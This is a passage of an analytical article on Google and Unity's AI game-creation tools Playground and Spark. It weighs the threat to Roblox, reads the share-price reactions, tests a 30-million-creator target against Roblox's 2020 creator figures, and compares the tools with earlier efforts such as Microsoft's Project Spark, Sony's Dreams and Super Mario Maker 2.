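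Moadel sees Playground as a direct threat to Roblox's core business because Roblox owns both the tools and the place where people play. Naidu expects only limited risk in the medium term because Roblox has an advantage as a social platform. Naidu has the better argument for now. Faster game-making does not change the fact that people go to Roblox largely because their friends are there, and that leaving means giving up their avatars, purchases and favourite games.

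The threat would become more serious if Google lowered the age limit, put Playground games inside YouTube and paid their creators. YouTube has far more users than Roblox and already shares advertising revenue with video creators. Google could extend that arrangement to games, but it has not said it will.

### What share prices can show

Unity's shares rose and Roblox's fell on the announcement before the New York market opened at 9:30 on 7 October. At 9:11, Moadel reported Unity up 4% at $46.57 and Roblox down 4% at $43.87. Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, was down 0.3%, about as much as the whole market. Sina's *谷歌联手 Unity (U.US)打造新一代游戏平台* (2026) reported larger moves, with Unity up nearly 6% and Roblox down nearly 5%. It was published at 9:50 New York time, but its figure for Unity is also from before the opening.

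A later report had Unity's shares down, so the early gain may not have lasted even a day.

The moves were much bigger on 30 January, the day after Google released Project Genie.

| Company | Close on 30 January | Before the opening on 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| Unity | Down about 24% | Up 4% to 6% |
| Roblox | Down about 13% | Down 4% to 5% |
| Take-Two | Down about 8% | Down 0.3% |

In January, Google looked like a competitor that might make game engines unnecessary, but in October it partnered with Unity, which makes one. Naidu said the partnership could reduce the fear that AI would make Unity's core software less necessary. Roblox's shares fell both times, possibly because Google was offering people another way to make something playable.

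The story is plausible, but the October prices are weak evidence for it. Few people trade before the market opens, so a few orders can move a price a lot. Unity's shares also move a lot on ordinary days. If their daily moves have a standard deviation of 4%, they will rise by 4% or more about one day in six without any important news. When Unity published its third-quarter results a month later, the shares rose by 22.8%, according to FinancialContent's *Unity (NYSE:U) reports upbeat Q3 2026, stock jumps 22.8%* (2026).

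A one-day fall of 24% is much too large to be ordinary variation, so Project Genie almost certainly worried investors, though they weren't necessarily right. Unity had a record quarter nine months later, but its profit came mainly from advertising, which makes the result weak evidence about whether world models will eventually replace engines. Share prices reflect expected earnings, and we can't use them to determine how good Spark is or how many people will use it.

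### How hard is it to reach 30 million creators?

The more ambitious version of the creator target, from MediaPost's headline, is "tens of millions." Unity counts about 3 billion people a month who play games made with its engine, so 30 million creators, a reasonable figure for testing the target, would be only 1% of them.

This uses the wrong group of people, which makes the target look easy. Playground is open to adults in the United States, who number about 270 million. Thirty million creators would be one in nine of them, counting people who never play games. Google could hardly reach this number without opening Playground in other countries, and even then it would need an average of 27,000 new creators a day for three years.

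John Riccitiello, an earlier Unity chief executive, had an even higher ambition. In MCV's *the chaos of democracy*, published during his time at the company, he says he would like to see 50 million people using Unity, because the world is better "when people know how to create, not just consume". When Unity prepared to list its shares in 2020, it reported about 1.5 million creators a month. The engine was free for beginners throughout this period, so price can't have kept the other 48.5 million away. Difficulty is a much better explanation, which is the best reason to think Spark could attract people the engine did not.

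#### Who counts as a creator

The result depends heavily on the definition. Roblox published unusually detailed figures for 2020, before generative AI could have affected them.

| People on Roblox in 2020 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Average daily users | 32.6 million |
| Active developers | 8 million |
| Developers and creators who earned any Robux | 1.25 million |
| Those who qualified to exchange Robux for money | 4,300 |

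Roblox's creator count could be given as 8 million or 4,300, depending on the definition. The larger number counts all active developers, about one in six of whom made something that earned any Robux, the platform's currency. The smaller number counts only those who could exchange Robux for money, about one in 1,900 active developers.

If Playground had 30 million creators, loosely defined, and the same proportions applied, about 4.7 million of them would make something that other people would spend a little on. About 16,000 would reach the level at which Roblox pays. The real proportions would probably be lower, because typing a prompt takes much less commitment than opening Roblox Studio. AI will increase the number of people who try to make a game much faster than the number who keep going.

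Registered accounts are an even looser measure, because an account still counts after its owner stops using it. Scratch, the children's programming system, passed the target long ago by that measure.

It might be more useful to define a creator as someone who publishes a game, gets at least ten other people to play it, and comes back to work on it in a later month. This excludes people who are only curious, but it doesn't require anyone to earn money. Google and Unity could easily count these people. If they report only "games created" or "users who have tried Playground", it will be hard to tell whether they have new creators or just a lot of visitors.

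#### Would anyone play the games?

Thirty million creators would also need players. If each published one game a year, and all 270 million American adults tried ten of these games a year, the average game would get 90 plays. Most would get far fewer, since popular games take a large share of plays. For comparison, developers released about 19,000 games on Steam in 2025, and many struggled to find an audience.

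Unity is familiar with this problem. In the MCV article, Charles Hinshaw, a former creative director at Unity, calls the spread of easy tools "a great win for everyone", especially when there are ways "to find signal in all the noise". He regards the "gold rush mentality" that came with it as the ugly side. Playground's creators can't sell anything, so they have less reason to join a gold rush. But they may lose interest if they publish three games and nobody plays them.

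### Project Spark and Dreams

Large companies have tried to turn players into game-makers before. Microsoft even used a similar name. Its Project Spark, released in 2014 for Windows and the Xbox One console, let people shape a landscape with a brush, fill it with ready-made characters and give each object a "brain". A brain was a list of simple rules that users built from tiles instead of typing code. The gate in the fox game might have had this one:

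```
WHEN  coins = 3  and  fox touches gate
DO    open gate
```

This was easier than ordinary programming, because a user couldn't misspell a tile or forget a bracket. But she still had to work out the rules herself, including the jump counter for a double jump. Microsoft charged for extra content at first, made it all free in 2015, and closed the service in August 2016, less than two years after its release.

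Sony's *Dreams* was more ambitious. Its developer, Media Molecule, released it for the PlayStation 4 in February 2020, at $40, with tools for sculpting, animation, music and game logic. People made impressive things with it, and critics loved it. But learning the tools could take weeks, and making a detailed game could take months. Anyone who wanted to play that game needed the same console and their own copy of *Dreams*. Creators couldn't export a game and sell it as a standalone product. Media Molecule stopped adding to *Dreams* in September 2023, although people could still use it.

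AI removes or reduces several of these difficulties:

- A user can ask for a double jump without knowing that it needs a counter.
- She can get a fox from a library or an image model instead of spending a weekend sculpting one.
- If she doesn't understand why the gate won't open, she can ask the AI to find the fault.

Project Spark's users still had to learn its tiles, and *Dreams* players had to learn its sculpting tools, so these gains are significant. They should help most with the first version of a game, when many beginners give up.

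Another improvement, unrelated to AI, is that Playground games run in a browser, so a friend can open one from a link on her phone. Sony could have made *Dreams* far easier to share by doing the same, although a phone in 2020 would have struggled with its graphics.

The problems with money and ownership remain. Spark appears to limit selling and exporting games, so its creators depend on Unity much as *Dreams* creators depended on Sony. Better AI would not help them if Unity lost interest in the product. To protect their work, creators need a way to export their games and some assurance about how long the service will run.

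AI also can't make people want to create games. Nintendo's 2019 game *Super Mario Maker 2* did that rather well without generative AI. It sold about 5.5 million copies in its first nine months, and by May 2020 its players had uploaded more than 10 million levels. They could make only one kind of game, but they already knew how Mario jumped, a simple level took minutes, and a large audience wanted more Mario levels. Playground gives creators much more freedom, but they start without that audience.
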